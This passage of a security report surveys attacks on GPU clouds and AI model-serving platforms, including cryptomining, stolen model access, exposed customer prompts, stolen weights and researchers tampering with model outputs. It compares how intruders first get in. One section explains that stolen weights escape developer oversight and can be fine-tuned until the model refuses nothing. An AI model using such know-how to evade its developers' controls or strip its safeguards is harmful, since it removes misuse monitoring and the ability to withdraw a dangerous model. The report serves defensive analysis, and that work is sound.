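The answers to these questions don't reflect how many tenants share the machine or what the passwords stored on it give access to. At Replicate, a password on one node gave access to the queue that carried all customers' prompts. The toolkit flaw would have had the same score if the node had held no password.

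### What attackers have done with their access

The most common harm on record is cryptocurrency mining. Wiz's review of the first half of 2026 found miners in model-serving systems at several providers, and one miner displayed a fake message about a training job. Mining suits attackers who know nothing about their victims, because it doesn't require them to find a buyer for anything.

Attackers can also steal access to models. An attacker with a company's key can send requests to a commercial model at the company's expense. Zenity also saw intruders use other people's open model servers to run AI agents that attacked third parties. The server's owner loses computing time, and the server's address appears in the third party's logs.

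| Harm | Strongest public evidence | Seen in a real attack? |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen computing time | Miners in the ShadowRay campaigns and on model servers | Yes, repeatedly |
| Stolen or resold model access | Attackers running their own agents through other people's servers | Use, yes; the evidence for resale is thinner |
| Exposed prompts | Chat transcripts of Notion's customers in the Fireworks breach | Yes |
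| Stolen weights | Unfinished weights taken from Fireworks | Yes |
| Altered models or outputs | Researchers' access to Replicate's queue; the arithmetic library changed by GPUBreach | Only by researchers, as far as is publicly known |
| Outage | GPU crashes caused by GPUThor; NHN Cloud's customers losing its programming interface for a time after the breach | Yes, as a side effect |

Altered outputs may be rarer because they are harder to profit from, or because victims rarely notice them. A cryptocurrency miner raises the electricity bill or slows the machine, but a slightly wrong answer from a model looks like an ordinary model mistake. To reach developers' computers, the Cursor attackers uploaded a malicious add-on to a download site rather than altering a model's outputs.

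The largest theft of personal data, from the payment company PAYCO in the NHN Cloud breach, had nothing to do with AI.

#### Why stolen weights matter for AI safety

A developer that controls the machines running its model can watch for misuse, close accounts, and withdraw the model if it turns out to be dangerous. None of these limits apply to someone with a copy of the weights. That person can also train the copy further until it no longer refuses anything, and the developer cannot take it back.

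*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, lists 38 ways to steal weights, including bribing employees and breaking into buildings. It defines five levels of security, from one that should stop amateurs to one that should withstand the top-priority operations of the most capable states. GPU clouds with open management networks and software two years out of date would struggle to keep out attackers near the bottom of that scale.

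Theft doesn't always matter this much. Many tenants of GPU clouds run open models, whose weights anyone can download, and a criminal who wants a model without safeguards can start with one of those. A stolen model adds danger only if it can do something the best open models can't. The main concern is therefore theft from the few developers with the most capable models, though they tend to rent whole servers rather than share them with other tenants.

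### Whether passwords matter more than GPU flaws

Many security professionals would rank GPU flaws low among their concerns. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, ranked poor management of identities and permissions first among cloud threats in 2026. AI system compromise entered the list at sixth, and concerns about the underlying cloud infrastructure dropped off because they scored so low. Wiz's *Cloud Threats Retrospective 2026* (2026) concludes that AI brought no entirely new class of cloud risk in 2025 and mainly created more places for familiar mistakes to occur. Wiz's later review describes attacks on AI infrastructure as "still a relatively low volume", even after they had roughly doubled in half a year.

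An attack by a criminal group that Wiz calls JINX-0163 fits this view. The group broke into a cloud-hosted AI development platform through one service account and stole thousands of secrets, including customers' credentials. Wiz's description of the attack mentions no GPU flaw.

Statistics on how intruders first get in are less consistent than one might expect.

| Source | Cases counted | Software flaws | Passwords and other identity problems | Misconfiguration |
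|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud | Attacks on customers' systems in Google Cloud, second half of 2025 | 44.5% | 27.2% | 21% |
| Mandiant, Google's team for investigating breaches | Its own cases across clouds and online software, second half of 2025 | 2% | 83% | 7% |
| Wiz | Documented cloud intrusions, February to December 2025 | 40% | 21% | 19% |

Mandiant's cases include break-ins to online office software, where the customer runs no server for an attacker to exploit and the obvious method is to trick an employee. Google Cloud counted attacks on programs that customers ran themselves. So passwords were a more common way in than software flaws in Mandiant's cases, but not in the other two sources. The flaws Google Cloud names were in web software such as React, so its figures give little reason to worry about GPUs either.

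These percentages cover only the first step of an attack. A container escape or a driver flaw normally comes later, once the attacker is running code, and on a GPU cloud she may be able to run code because she is a paying customer. An investigator recording how she got in would then list neither a flaw nor a stolen password. An attack can also involve both, as at Replicate, where a container escape led to the password for the queue.

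A customer's security software runs inside the customer's own containers or virtual machines, so only the provider could detect an attacker who controls the host underneath.

This explains how GPU flaws could be undercounted, but it isn't evidence that attackers use them often. A company that only buys model access, or rents machines for its own programs, should still protect its keys first, because the known victims lost control through theirs. The risk is different for a provider that puts unrelated customers on the same GPU node. It may go years without an escape, but one customer who exploits an unpatched driver could then reach everyone else on the machine.
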